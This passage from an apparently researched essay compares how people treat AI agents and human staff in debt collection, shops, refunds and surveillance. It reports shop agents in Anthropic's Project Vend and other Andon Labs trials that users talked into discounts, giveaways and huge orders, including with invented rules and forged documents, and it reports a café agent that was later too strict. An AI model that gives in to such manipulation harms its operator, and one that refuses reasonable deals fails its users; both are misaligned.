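Choi and colleagues think AI callers may be uniquely damaging, because weak human callers did no such lasting harm. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend paid 15 yuan less per 1,000 that day, and those assigned to a junior caller paid 11 yuan less, but both groups soon caught up. However, these shortfalls were much smaller than the AI's. About 8% of the AI's first-day shortfall in the trial became permanent. If the same share of the weekend shortfall did, the lasting loss would be about 1 yuan per 1,000, which the study probably couldn't detect. So a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done just as much lasting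 damage.

### Promises to a machine

AI and human callers both try to get borrowers to promise to pay. In first conversations on day 2, 44% of borrowers promised the AI they would pay, about 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human. Borrowers who promised a human were 25 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who spoke to a human but made no promise. With the AI, the difference was only 13 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that promises to a machine feel less binding, perhaps because people don't think they owe it anything.

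Some of the gap comes from mislabelled calls. A research assistant read 200 transcripts and found a real promise in 84 of the 100 calls that the AI had marked as containing one, and in 5 of the other 100. Correcting for these errors raises the AI's 13 points to about 16, still well below 25. Human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the following day, which should have made same-day payment less common among their borrowers.

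A bigger difficulty is that borrowers choose whether to promise. A borrower who doesn't intend to pay may promise a machine that he will, just to end the call, but argue with a person. A promise made to a machine would then be weaker evidence that the borrower will pay, even if promises to machines and to people are equally binding.

Human callers also followed up sooner, typically about an hour and a half after a promise, compared with more than three and a half hours for the AI. Some borrowers may therefore have kept their promises because the second call came sooner. Taken at face value, Choi and colleagues' estimates imply that the timing of calls accounts for about 3 points of the 9-point first-day gap.

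*AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared human and AI contact in a more recent experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants felt more stigma with a human, but they also felt more empathy and thought the exchange was fairer and more likely to make them reciprocate. They trusted both equally. Stigma is close to perceived social judgment, and a wish to reciprocate could make a promise harder to break. These are reported feelings and perceptions, so they support the explanation but don't show that it accounts for the missing money.

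### A poor caller with a script

The rival explanation is that the AI wasn't very good at the job. Its conversations averaged 28 seconds, compared with 47 for human callers. Borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on either within ten seconds, so the difference isn't mainly due to people hanging up on the AI right away. The AI ended 22% of its calls after a long silence. It also went straight to its closing lines if a borrower shouted or said something that fitted none of its categories.

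Improving the AI helped somewhat. The lender upgraded it several times and randomly assigned debts to the old and new versions. Collections by day 5 were 30 yuan per 1,000 higher with the fourth version in the study than with the first, a quarter of the average gap. The lender mostly changed speech recognition and language understanding, so ordinary competence evidently matters. But human callers then collected less on day 6 because the better AI had left them harder cases, and the upgrade made no measurable difference to the lasting damage.

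Human callers had another advantage before April 2022 because they were much quicker to ring a borrower's parents and colleagues, whom Felson would call "handlers". The lender then stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI's shortfall by day 4 fell from about 133 yuan per 1,000 to 94. Other things may have changed at the same time, but this suggests that some of the human callers' success came from the disapproval of people the borrower knew. An AI can make such calls too, though whether a lender should allow them is a separate question.

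The best evidence that skill doesn't explain everything comes from an older study of loan offers by Luo and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues cite. The AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but its success rate fell by 80% when it began by disclosing that it was an AI. The disclosure changed what customers believed but not the AI's abilities. Refusing an offer isn't the same as ignoring a debt, but the result makes it hard to believe that today's more fluent AI voices will close the gap with human callers if customers know they are talking to an AI.

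Both explanations are probably partly right, but this study can't show how much of the gap each accounts for. A repeat with current technology would help. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) reports that voice agents built on large language models now make such calls, although the paper's own Thai agent speaks only pre-approved sentences to stay within the law. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different weakness in newer models, which conceded too much compared with humans when tested as negotiators. *Everyone is unique* (2026) reports that most existing models succeeded less than 75% of the time with simulated debtors of varied personality. Neither result shows how real borrowers treat a modern AI caller.

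### Customers who talked an AI shopkeeper into discounts

An AI that gives in too easily is a bigger problem in a shop, where customers try to persuade it. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat app.

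According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, employees talked the agent into handing out numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

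For the second phase, the operators switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools. It could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. It also had to check costs and delivery times before giving a quote. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, had to approve the first agent's financial decisions.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive agent turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Customers seem to have switched from one method to another, though some of the refunds were presumably justified. Counting discounts alone would have made the new controls seem much more effective than they were.

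Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to the forced checks and better instructions than to the executive, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks, so some of the fall would probably have happened without these changes.

Some of the misconduct was ordinary theft. An employee told the agent that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. The agent, which could not see who opened the fridge, proposed messaging the unidentified thieves and then offered the employee a job as a security guard at less than the minimum wage.

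In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes an agent that kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could message it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, it gave away almost all its stock within days and was more than $1,000 in debt. One journalist got it to give in after more than 140 messages, and another invented a company rule. A newer model with an AI executive kept to its rules for a while, but everything became free again after somebody produced forged company documents.

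Any AI agent with a public channel may face 70 people who are all looking for a weak spot and can read each other's attempts, which rarely happens to a single clerk. Under the decision rule, however, these journalists had very little to deter them, because Anthropic had invited them to misbehave. Their expected penalty was zero, and they had almost no moral reason to hold back. The experiment therefore shows how an agent behaved under pressure, but it is little evidence of how many ordinary customers would apply that pressure.

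The same caution applies to Andon Labs' other machines. By August 2025 the company had seven in the offices of AI and related companies, with over 500 users, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). On most days, people at each site tried several times to fool or manipulate the agent. In the most expensive episode, the agent promised goods that would have cost about $493,000 in return for $40. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, so almost none of that money was lost.

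Agents often became more careful when well-meaning users or Andon Labs staff reminded them that they were supposed to make a profit. Those users acted as guardians, like a shopper who tells a cashier that another customer has switched a price label. An agent that deals with each customer in a private chat loses this protection because nobody else can see the conversation.

### AI-run shops in 2026

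Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public, including a café in Stockholm. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, said the café's agent had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. That was part of the reason the company replaced the agent's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The new agent was much harder to manipulate, but it was sometimes too strict. It turned down a customer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, which Petersson thought was a reasonable deal. The café's results also seemed to improve after the change, but he pointed out that the two periods aren't comparable because the first model handled the rush of publicity after the opening.

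At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna has taken over the manager's office work, and human attendants work in the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Labs told Blooloop, a trade publication, that Luna hired people because some of the work, such as preventing theft, requires a physical body.

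When a reporter from NBC News (2026) asked Luna for a discount on a candle, it refused, replying that there were no freebies. Luna did better than the first vending machine, but one polite request is a very easy test. The shop may also provide little evidence about misconduct, since Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes it as having no customers and losing money fast.

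None of these businesses tests how the public treats an unattended machine. The founders told Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast, that they put the first machine in an office because they expected people to vandalise it in a public place. They may well have been right, but placing it in an office could not show how much vandalism there would have been in public.

### Pranks, false pictures and driverless taxis

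Customers at drive-through restaurants have played with AI systems too. In a video that spread widely in 2025, a man ordered 18,000 cups of water from the AI at a Taco Bell, and a human employee took over. Taco Bell, which had the system in several hundred American restaurants by then, said it was reconsidering where to use it.

A prank like this doesn't fit the decision rule very well, because the customer gains only a laugh and doesn't try to avoid detection. Someone who tried it on a cashier would have to face her, and she wouldn't start preparing the order. A limit on quantities in the AI system could have stopped this prank. It wouldn't stop a prankster who places a believable order and drives off, but he could do the same to a cashier.

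False refund claims cost shops more, and they don't depend on AI. In *Having Your Cake and Eating It*, Sun, Oest and colleagues describe underground forums where people sell refund fraud as a service, deceiving online retailers and exploiting gaps in their rules. Image generators make such fraud easier, because a customer can now fake a photo of a broken plate.

A realistic fake picture can fool a clerk as easily as an AI agent, so the weakness lies in accepting pictures as proof. A customer returning a coat at a refund desk still has to hand it over, and somebody could examine it. Shops are more exposed when they don't want the goods back, as with spoiled food or cheap crockery. Before blaming a newly installed AI agent for a rise in losses on such claims, a shop should check whether losses also rose on the claims its clerks handled.

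Driverless taxis have suffered more serious damage. A crowd in San Francisco set fire to an empty Waymo car in February 2024. People burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Waymo stopped serving part of the city for a time. An empty car is probably an easier target than one with a driver, since attackers don't have to worry about hurting anybody. But the attackers were people in the street during unrest, so these incidents don't show how passengers behave.

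Unlike the crowd, passengers have the car to themselves, like the children on the back seat of the Manchester buses, so prediction 3 implies more damage than in an ordinary taxi. But they book through an account and the car has cameras, so it is more like the locked shop than the ice-cream shop with an open door. An operator could test the prediction by comparing cleaning and repair costs per trip with those of ordinary taxis on similar routes at similar hours. Late-night trips would be the most informative, because drunk passengers think less about what a camera might record.

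### Insults, and the staff who remain

Shouting at a chatbot differs from cheating it, because the user usually gains nothing by shouting and the chatbot may suffer nothing. Some evidence suggests that people are ruder to machines. In 2015, the psychologists Hill, Ford and Farreras compared 100 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot to 100 online conversations between people, and found more swearing with the chatbot. But people talked to Cleverbot for amusement, while a customer who has waited a week for a refund is in a different mood, whether a person or an AI answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often customers insult AI service agents.

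The debt collection study can't provide that figure either. The AI grouped shouting with the many other responses it couldn't classify, and the published results don't separate abuse from complaints about the number of calls.

For verbal abuse, prediction 2 (fewer attacks on staff) can hold even if customers become ruder. Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls a day, and callers insult staff in 5% of them. An AI then starts handling 800 of the calls, and callers insult it in 15% of those. Total insults rise from 50 to 130 a day, but if callers treat the remaining staff as before, staff hear only 10 of them.

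The result changes if the 200 remaining calls are the ones the AI has already failed to resolve. If a quarter of these callers are abusive, the staff hear 50 insults, as many as before, but because only a fifth of the staff remain, each employee hears five times as many. (All these rates are invented.) Letting the AI end an abusive conversation wouldn't help the staff if the caller then rang one of them.

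*Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the debt study, contains a hint of this. Some human callers happened to be given more borrowers with low credit scores. An extra 2 percentage points of such borrowers in a caller's workload made the caller 3.7 percentage points more likely to quit within three months. That effect is surprisingly large for a small change in workload, so it would be worth replicating. The callers may also have left because of lost pay, since their bonuses depended on what they collected. Either way, a company that gives the easy cases to an AI makes the average case left to its human staff harder.

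Some people worry that abusing machines makes users ruder to people. The closest evidence comes from the debt trial, and it is indirect. Borrowers whom the AI had called for four days remained slightly less cooperative with the humans who took over. But the researchers measured payments, not rudeness, and these borrowers may have resented the lender for using an AI rather than picked up a habit from talking to it. To test for spillover, a company could randomly assign callers to speak to a human either immediately or after a short conversation with an AI, and compare how the two groups speak to the staff.

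### Counting incidents

The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) covers several machines, dozens of people and hundreds of messages as a single case, with losses of over $1,000. Another case could involve one person and one false claim, so counting cases wouldn't show how common misconduct is.

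A rate also needs a count of the occasions when someone could have misbehaved. Andon Labs came closest to providing a rate, reporting several attempts a day at each of seven sites and more than 500 users. Even two attempts a day at each site would make at least 14 in total, but these could have come from 14 different people or from a few people trying repeatedly. The users also worked in or near the AI industry, where people often try to break agents for fun.

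No newsroom ran the same shop with a human manager, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to the AI. A person presumably wouldn't have bought a PlayStation for "marketing purposes" and then given it away, but human staff have their own weaknesses, such as undercharging their friends.

Petersson has a partial remedy for one-off incidents. Andon Labs copies the agent's history up to the point where something went wrong and replays it from there many times with different models. It did this with an AI radio station that had played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. In 25 replays for each model, xAI's Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though zero out of 25 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The method also doesn't measure how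 often people make such requests.

The missing cases are probably the least conspicuous ones. The journalists wanted everyone to know what they had done, and the man who ordered 18,000 cups of water became famous for it, but a customer who tells a refund agent a plausible lie gets his money and says nothing. Andon Labs could read almost every conversation with its customers because it had only seven machines. A large retailer can't do that, and even a complete transcript wouldn't show whether a customer was lying about, for example, having worn the coat he returned.

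The Chinese lender could detect a lasting loss of 7 yuan in 1,000 because it knew what everyone owed and had assigned the callers at random. A retailer could get similar evidence by randomly assigning refund requests to an AI agent or a clerk. Someone who doesn't know which of them handled each request would then inspect the returned goods.

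## Cameras, alerts and remote staff as substitutes

Companies that withdraw staff often replace them with devices such as cameras, alarms or screens showing remote employees. These devices can make people feel watched, detect what they do, and bring someone to respond. In the decision rule, feeling watched raises m, the moral and social cost of misconduct. Detection raises p if users know about it, and someone must respond for the penalty, F, to be imposed. A good refund clerk does all three, but a device may do only some of them. For example, a hidden camera can detect misconduct but doesn't make people feel watched, while a poster of a pair of eyes can only make them feel watched.

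### What the camera reviews found

The largest body of evidence is on surveillance cameras. In *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) combined 76 evaluations that compared changes in crime in places that installed cameras with changes in places that didn't. They express the results as a ratio, where 1.14 means that crime was about 12% lower than if it had followed the trend in the comparison areas (1 − 1/1.14).

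Published summaries convert the same ratio to a percentage in slightly different ways. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) gives an overall reduction of 10%, while the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021) gives 13%. The reductions in the table come directly from the ratios.

| Type of scheme or crime | Evaluations | Ratio (95% interval) | Reduction |
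|---|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 76 | 1.14 (1.07–1.22) | 12% |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05–2.39) | 37% |
| Someone watches live | 54 | 1.17 (1.08–1.27) | 15% |
| Recording only | – | 1.02 (0.95–1.08) | 2% |
| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 8% |
| Cameras plus several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22–1.88) | 34% |
| Violent crime, all schemes | 29 | 1.05 (0.95–1.16) | 5% |

Live monitoring seems to make most of the difference, but some of its apparent benefit may come from other differences between Britain and the other countries studied. Of the 54 evaluations with live monitoring, 30 were British, and no British evaluation tested cameras that only recorded. British schemes also did better in general, with a ratio of 1.26. If every evaluation had counted equally, the 24 live schemes outside Britain would have averaged about 1.07, not far above the 1.02 for recording alone.

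The result for car parks is also disputed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* lists a 2017 review limited to randomised and natural experiments. The review's seven studies found crime reductions of 24–28% on streets and in city underground stations, but no effect in parking facilities. Seven studies are too few to settle the question for any one setting, but some of the older car park schemes also added better lighting, which might account for part of their success.

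Older studies may also have missed real effects elsewhere, because authorities often put cameras where crime was already common. SNS's *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime* (2024) reports that studies that account for this find reductions in crime of 20–25% in urban areas, especially in theft.

### Stockholm's underground

One of those studies, *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2015), examined the Stockholm underground, which put cameras in all 100 of its stations between late 2006 and 2008. Signs at the entrances and on the platforms announced the cameras. The stations got them at different times, in an order unrelated to their crime rates, so Priks could compare stations that had cameras with stations still waiting for them.

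Crime fell at once by about 25%, or 34 offences per station per year, at 17 stations in the city centre, but it didn't fall at 80 stations further out. Pickpocketing in the centre dropped by about a fifth, while assaults and drug offences stayed the same. Roughly one in seven of the prevented offences seems to have moved to the area just outside the stations, where the operator had no cameras.

When a passenger rang to report something, three officers in a call centre could look at the station through the cameras and send guards. Guards and police patrolled closer to the stations in the centre than to those in the suburbs, so they could arrive in time. If that is why the cameras worked only in the centre, a company can't replace guards with cameras, because the cameras work only when guards are nearby. But the cameras may instead have worked there because professional pickpockets, who look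 out for cameras, operate mainly in the centre. Priks couldn't tell which explanation was right.

His data leave out graffiti because the police changed how they recorded it, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of damage that conductors seem to have prevented on the Manchester buses.

### Two cameras and eighty buses

Go-Ahead Northern, a bus company in the north of England, had much the same problem as Manchester. Damage to its driver-only double-deckers, mostly on the upper deck, cost about £250,000 a year. In November 1985 the company fitted one bus with two video cameras, as Poyner describes in *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism* (1988). The recorder could record from only one camera at a time, and the driver turned it on when a noisy group boarded.

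Staff checked the bus after each run. If they found damage, they watched the tape, worked out the child's school from the uniform and took the tape to the head teacher. One father refused to believe his daughter had written on a window in lipstick until he saw the recording, and then paid £25.

The depot had about 80 buses. By late 1986 two of them had working cameras and three had dummy cameras, but staff visiting schools told children that every bus had a camera. By May 1987 the depot was repairing a third as many seats as a year earlier, and it had cut its cleaners from six to two. Damage fell across the whole fleet, presumably because children didn't know which buses had working cameras.

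The evidence is weaker than the size of the fall suggests. The repair records begin after the first camera was running, and Poyner had no similar depot for comparison. The cameras also coincided with television coverage, school visits and bills to parents, so nobody can say what two cameras would have achieved alone. An AI system could easily check every recording, which the company couldn't, but someone would still have to visit the school.

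### Pictures of eyes

Making people feel watched can reduce theft in one place without reducing it much overall. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, put signs with a pair of staring eyes above the bicycle racks at three places on a university campus in Newcastle. Thefts there fell from 39 to 15 in a year, but thefts on the rest of the campus rose from 31 to 51, so the total hardly changed.

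The researchers had chosen the three places for their high theft rates, and theft often falls anyway at places chosen this way. The racks accounted for a little under half of thefts in previous years but 56% in the year before the signs, so that year was probably unusual, but this can't explain a fall of 62%. The signs also carried a written warning and the police logo, and thieves may have thought that patrols or cameras had come with them. In that case the signs worked by raising p, and the eyes may have added nothing.

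Experiments on images of eyes without a warning have had mixed results. Wang, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, combined 91 articles and found a small effect. If 50 people in 100 would behave well without the eyes, about 56 would with them. But two earlier meta-analyses described by the British Psychological Society, one with nearly 20,000 participants, found no effect on generosity. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* also found no evidence of an effect, in a setting closer to a refund agent's chat window.

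Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, gave 355 students $10 to share with a stranger. Those who saw eyes on the screen gave no more than the others and didn't feel more watched. Another group, who knew that the other students in the room would see their decisions, felt more watched but gave no more either. This experiment measured generosity. The Zurich students lied less to a live listener, so people may care more about being caught in a lie than about looking mean.

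*Big brother*, an experiment on how surveillance affects vision, by contrast cites a meta-analysis in which eye images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%, compared with 16% for cameras. The comparison isn't fair, because much of the research on eyes concerns minor acts such as littering, while the camera figure is for crime. Participants in the experiment itself felt only mildly watched with several cameras pointing at them. An AI agent that only displays a face or a monitoring notice probably can't be relied on to make customers feel much more watched than that.

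### Screens that show shoppers themselves

Many self-checkouts have a public view monitor, a screen that shows customers live video of themselves. According to Security Magazine, retail security researchers judge such devices by a test called "See, Get, Fear". To be deterred, a thief has to see the device, understand what it does, and fear that it will get him arrested.

The Loss Prevention Research Council (LPRC), an American group supported by retailers and security suppliers, asked people who had stolen at a chain's self-checkouts in the previous three months what deterred them. Some said the monitors did, but the thieves also thought it was easier to get away with stealing when employees paid them less attention. What thieves say deters them may not match how they behave.

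Store trials avoid that difficulty. Hayes and Downs (2011), in *Controlling Retail Theft with CCTV Domes, CCTV Public View Monitors*, randomly assigned monitors, camera domes or locked plastic boxes among 47 stores and concluded that all three helped control theft. They put the devices in the aisles, where a thief decides whether to pick something up. A thief would see a monitor at the checkout later, when he may already have decided not to pay.

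### Prompts for missed scans

Newer systems use AI to compare self-checkout video with the list of scanned items. If a bottle passes the scanner without registering, the system can pause the sale, show the customer a message, or call the attendant.

In Hopkins's study, customers who saw such a message corrected themselves more than 80% of the time. Because the customer responds to the prompt, it works without a guard or an attendant. It also accuses nobody, since a thief and someone with a smudged barcode see the same message. But a thief who gets a second chance whenever the system detects the theft loses nothing by trying.

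The figure comes from retailers that chose to install the technology, and it excludes items the system missed. Walmart had installed missed-scan cameras in more than 1,000 stores by 2019 and said losses had fallen where it used them. In 2020 a group of its employees circulated a video in which the system missed unscanned goods and raised alarms about innocent behaviour. Walmart replied that it had improved the software and that there were now fewer alerts. Neither side published an error rate. Fewer alerts could mean fewer false alarms, but they could equally mean more missed thefts.

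An AI refund agent could use the same kind of prompt. If a customer claims a coat is unworn but the photograph shows a crease at the elbow, the agent can ask him to check his answer before it decides on the refund.

### Facial recognition in shops

Facial recognition compares the people entering a shop with a list of suspected offenders and alerts staff to a match. It can flag people whom staff would not recognise themselves, since a clerk in a large city recognises very few of her customers.

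The most useful public figures come from Foodstuffs North Island's 2024 trial of facial recognition in 25 New Zealand supermarkets. An evaluation commissioned by the company estimated that the trial reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. The country's Privacy Commissioner, who found the trial lawful in June 2025, reported 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. In the other cases, almost a third of the total, customers relied on an employee to notice the mismatch.

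Companies tend to report larger reductions. Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, reported a 46% fall in logged incidents at its first trial stores. Logged incidents depend on what staff write down, as the railway patrols showed, and a couple of stores can easily have a few unusually good months. *The Deterrent Effect*, by LVT, which sells outdoor surveillance units to retailers, reports falls of 62% in high-risk crimes and 69% in grab-and-go thefts. The 62% fall is about five times the average reduction in the review by Piza and colleagues. The units may be unusually effective, or the shops may have had unusually high crime beforehand, but a seller also has a strong incentive to publicise its best results.

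### False accusations

A false accusation harms the accused customer far more than the shop. In the most serious case so far, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 of using facial recognition recklessly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The FTC said the system had produced thousands of false matches, and employees had followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of them. One of the customers searched was an eleven-year-old girl. Over five days, more than 130 stores received over 900 alerts for the same person.

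Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier. But it accepted a settlement that bans it from using facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC said the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it and had loaded it with poor-quality pictures. Better software alone wouldn't have solved the problem with the pictures.

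Recent British cases involve Facewatch, a facial recognition supplier. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's in London took Warren Rajah's shopping from him and told him to leave, in front of other customers. The system had raised an alert about someone else. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to prove that he wasn't on a watchlist. In April 2025 a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, who was 66, that it had barred him for stealing goods worth £75. On the visit in question he had paid for his only purchase, a £7 packet of cat treats.

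Both shops apologised and offered vouchers, £75 to Rajah and £25 to Long, who refused his. Sainsbury's said that the technology had worked and that staff had approached the wrong person. Facewatch called both cases human error. They may be right, but even perfectly accurate software would not have prevented either accusation. In Rajah's case the mistake came after the alert, and in Long's it presumably came when somebody wrongly added him to the list. The software's accuracy rate does not include either kind of mistake.

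The list also makes a mistake last longer. A clerk who wrongly suspects a customer may forget him within a week, but a system will recognise him each time he returns. WinFuture's *Ladendiebstahl* (2026) reports that innocent people in Britain have found it hard to get off such lists, and TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a "blame game" that leaves them stranded. Nobody has published a count of false accusations per thousand customers, with or without the technology. Security guards accused innocent people long before they had phone alerts, so these cases don't prove that the technology has made false accusations more common.

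Two Australian rulings suggest that regulators also consider why a shop uses facial recognition. In September 2025 the Privacy Commissioner ruled that Kmart had broken the law by scanning the faces of everyone who entered 28 of its stores in order to catch refund fraud. The commissioner thought the scans did too little against fraud to justify including so many people who were under no suspicion. Kmart said it had kept images only when they matched someone it suspected of refund fraud. In February 2026 a tribunal accepted the use of facial recognition by Bunnings, a hardware chain, against serious theft and violence towards staff, but found that Bunnings had not told its customers enough about it. A shop whose AI refund agent demanded a face scan would be in a position much closer to Kmart's.

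### Staff on a screen

Some businesses keep human workers but have them work remotely. At a few restaurants in New York, cashiers in the Philippines greet customers by video link and help them order. The remote age checks in the Dutch tobacco experiment worked similarly and were stricter than the checks in the shops.

Remote staff may preserve honesty better than a machine does. The Zurich students were more honest on the phone with a live person than with a recording, even though they couldn't see the person, who asked no questions. A cashier on a screen can both see and talk to customers, so customers should still feel most of the social judgment they would feel in person. But there seem to be no published figures on theft or abuse at shops with remote cashiers, and a cashier who watches six shops may give little attention to each.

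Remote staff can't physically step in when they see misconduct. British camera operators have had this problem for decades. Gaffney and colleagues describe control rooms where operators watched crimes happen and could only ring the public emergency number, and the police gave their calls no priority. An operator who can stop a sale, lock a cabinet or speak through a loudspeaker is more useful than one who can only watch. An AI refund agent is better placed because it can withhold the payment.

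### When nobody comes

Beck and Willis, in *Context-Specific Measures of CCTV Effectiveness in the Retail Sector*, measured how quickly the effect of cameras can fade. A British fashion chain installed real or dummy cameras in 15 stores, all with screens at the entrances. Three stores had security staff constantly watching the pictures, six relied on the manager to look when there was time, and six had dummy cameras. After three months, losses had fallen from 2.45% of sales to 1.97%. Monitoring made little difference at first, as losses fell by 23% in the stores with dummies and by 17% in those with full-time monitoring.

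The gain had disappeared by six months, when the ten stores that completed that stage were together losing 2.25% of sales, the same share they had lost before the cameras.

It isn't clear which stores did worst. As a share of sales, losses rose by 38% in the stores with full-time monitoring and fell by 27% in those with dummy cameras. But the number of items lost fell by 26% under full-time monitoring and rose by 9% with dummy cameras. Both measures can be right about the monitored stores only if their weekly sales dropped by almost half. A seasonal slump might explain part of that, but an error in the stocktakes seems at least as likely. The study also had no stores without cameras for comparison, so losses might have risen and fallen anyway.

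The staffed kiosks on the London Underground also stopped deterring robbers, who had probably learned that the kiosks didn't lead to arrests. In Stockholm, where an operator could send guards, the reduction lasted. These places differed in many other ways, but thieves can find out by stealing something whether anyone responds, and they can tell their friends. Poyner thought children on the northern buses might eventually work out which cameras were real.

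Software can send alerts much faster than people can deal with them. Suppose an AI refund agent pays every claim at once but flags half of all false claims for staff to investigate later. If staff have time for two in five flagged claims, a false claim has a 20% chance of discovery, the break-even value of p in the £200 coat example. If they get busier and manage only three in ten, the chance drops to 15%. The man with the coat won't notice the change immediately, but someone who returns a coat every month probably will.

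## The guardian functions an AI service must perform

Good service staff protect a business by doing several jobs more or less at once. Amsterdam bus drivers checked every ticket, Manchester conductors discouraged vandals by going upstairs to collect fares, and a trained bank teller asks a nervous customer what the cash is for. The operator (the company that runs an AI service) can consider these jobs separately and decide whether the AI agent should do each one, a person must do it, or the service can manage without it. The evidence on staffed and unstaffed services suggests there are eight such jobs.

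| Function | What the refund clerk does | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Make it known that someone is checking | Stands at the desk and looks up | Only to carry out the checks |
| Verify claims | Examines the receipt and the coat | To inspect goods and review doubtful cases |
| Set and state rules | Explains that the store doesn't take back worn clothes | To write the rules |
| Refuse and intervene | Keeps the money in the till | Not for payments, but usually on premises |
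| Protect other people | Calms the queue, notices a frightened customer | Often |
| Escalate | Calls the manager or a guard | Yes, to receive the case |
| Keep records that allow correction | Notes what happened and can explain it later | To hear appeals |
| Help honest users avoid mistakes | Points out the wrong box on the form | Rarely |

### Telling customers about the checks

A clerk shows customers she is watching mostly by being there. An AI agent has to tell them, and vague warnings will probably have little effect, since pictures of eyes and reminders of being judged had no reliable effect in experiments. The bus company in northern England had more success when it told children that every bus had a camera, which was mostly untrue.

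The refund agent could tell the man with the coat that the warehouse inspects returned clothes and that the store closes the accounts of people who make false claims. It should do this before asking what was wrong with the coat, because a warning given after he has said he never wore it can't prevent the lie and may only prompt him to improve it. The store needn't reveal how it chooses parcels for inspection, but it shouldn't keep the inspections themselves secret, since secret rules seemed to backfire in the Paderborn experiment.

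Pretending to inspect parcels costs less than inspecting them, but regular customers will eventually find out that nobody opens them. An exaggerated threat may also scare an honest customer out of claiming a refund the store owes her.

### Checking claims when most people are honest

Fare-dodging fell sharply on Amsterdam's buses after drivers began checking every ticket. An AI agent can be just as thorough with refunds, comparing each claim with the order, the delivery record and the customer's earlier returns. But it can't physically inspect the returned item, and customers can fake photographs, so somebody has to open at least some of the parcels.

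Checking every claim also casts suspicion on many honest customers. Suppose a store receives 100,000 refund claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and its AI checker catches 90% of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones (the rates are invented). It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones, so only about 27% of its flags are correct.

The calculation is easier to extend when it uses odds:

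odds that a flag is right = odds of fraud before the check × (share of frauds flagged ÷ share of honest claims flagged)

Here that gives (2 ÷ 98) × (90 ÷ 5) = 18 ÷ 49, or 18 correct flags for every 49 wrong ones. The checker is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as it is to flag an honest one, but honest claims are 49 times as common.

A second check multiplies the odds again. If an employee opens the flagged parcels and confirms 90% of the frauds but mistakenly confirms 10% of the honest claims as fraud, she is nine times as likely to confirm a fraud as an honest claim. The odds rise to 162 to 49, so 77% of the refusals are right. The table compares her with a colleague who mostly trusts the AI and confirms 95% of the frauds but also 60% of the honest claims.

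| Who decides | Frauds refused | Honest claims refused | Refusals that are right | Frauds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 200 |
| AI, then a careful employee | 1,620 | 490 | 77% | 380 |
| AI, then an employee who trusts it | 1,710 | 2,940 | 37% | 290 |

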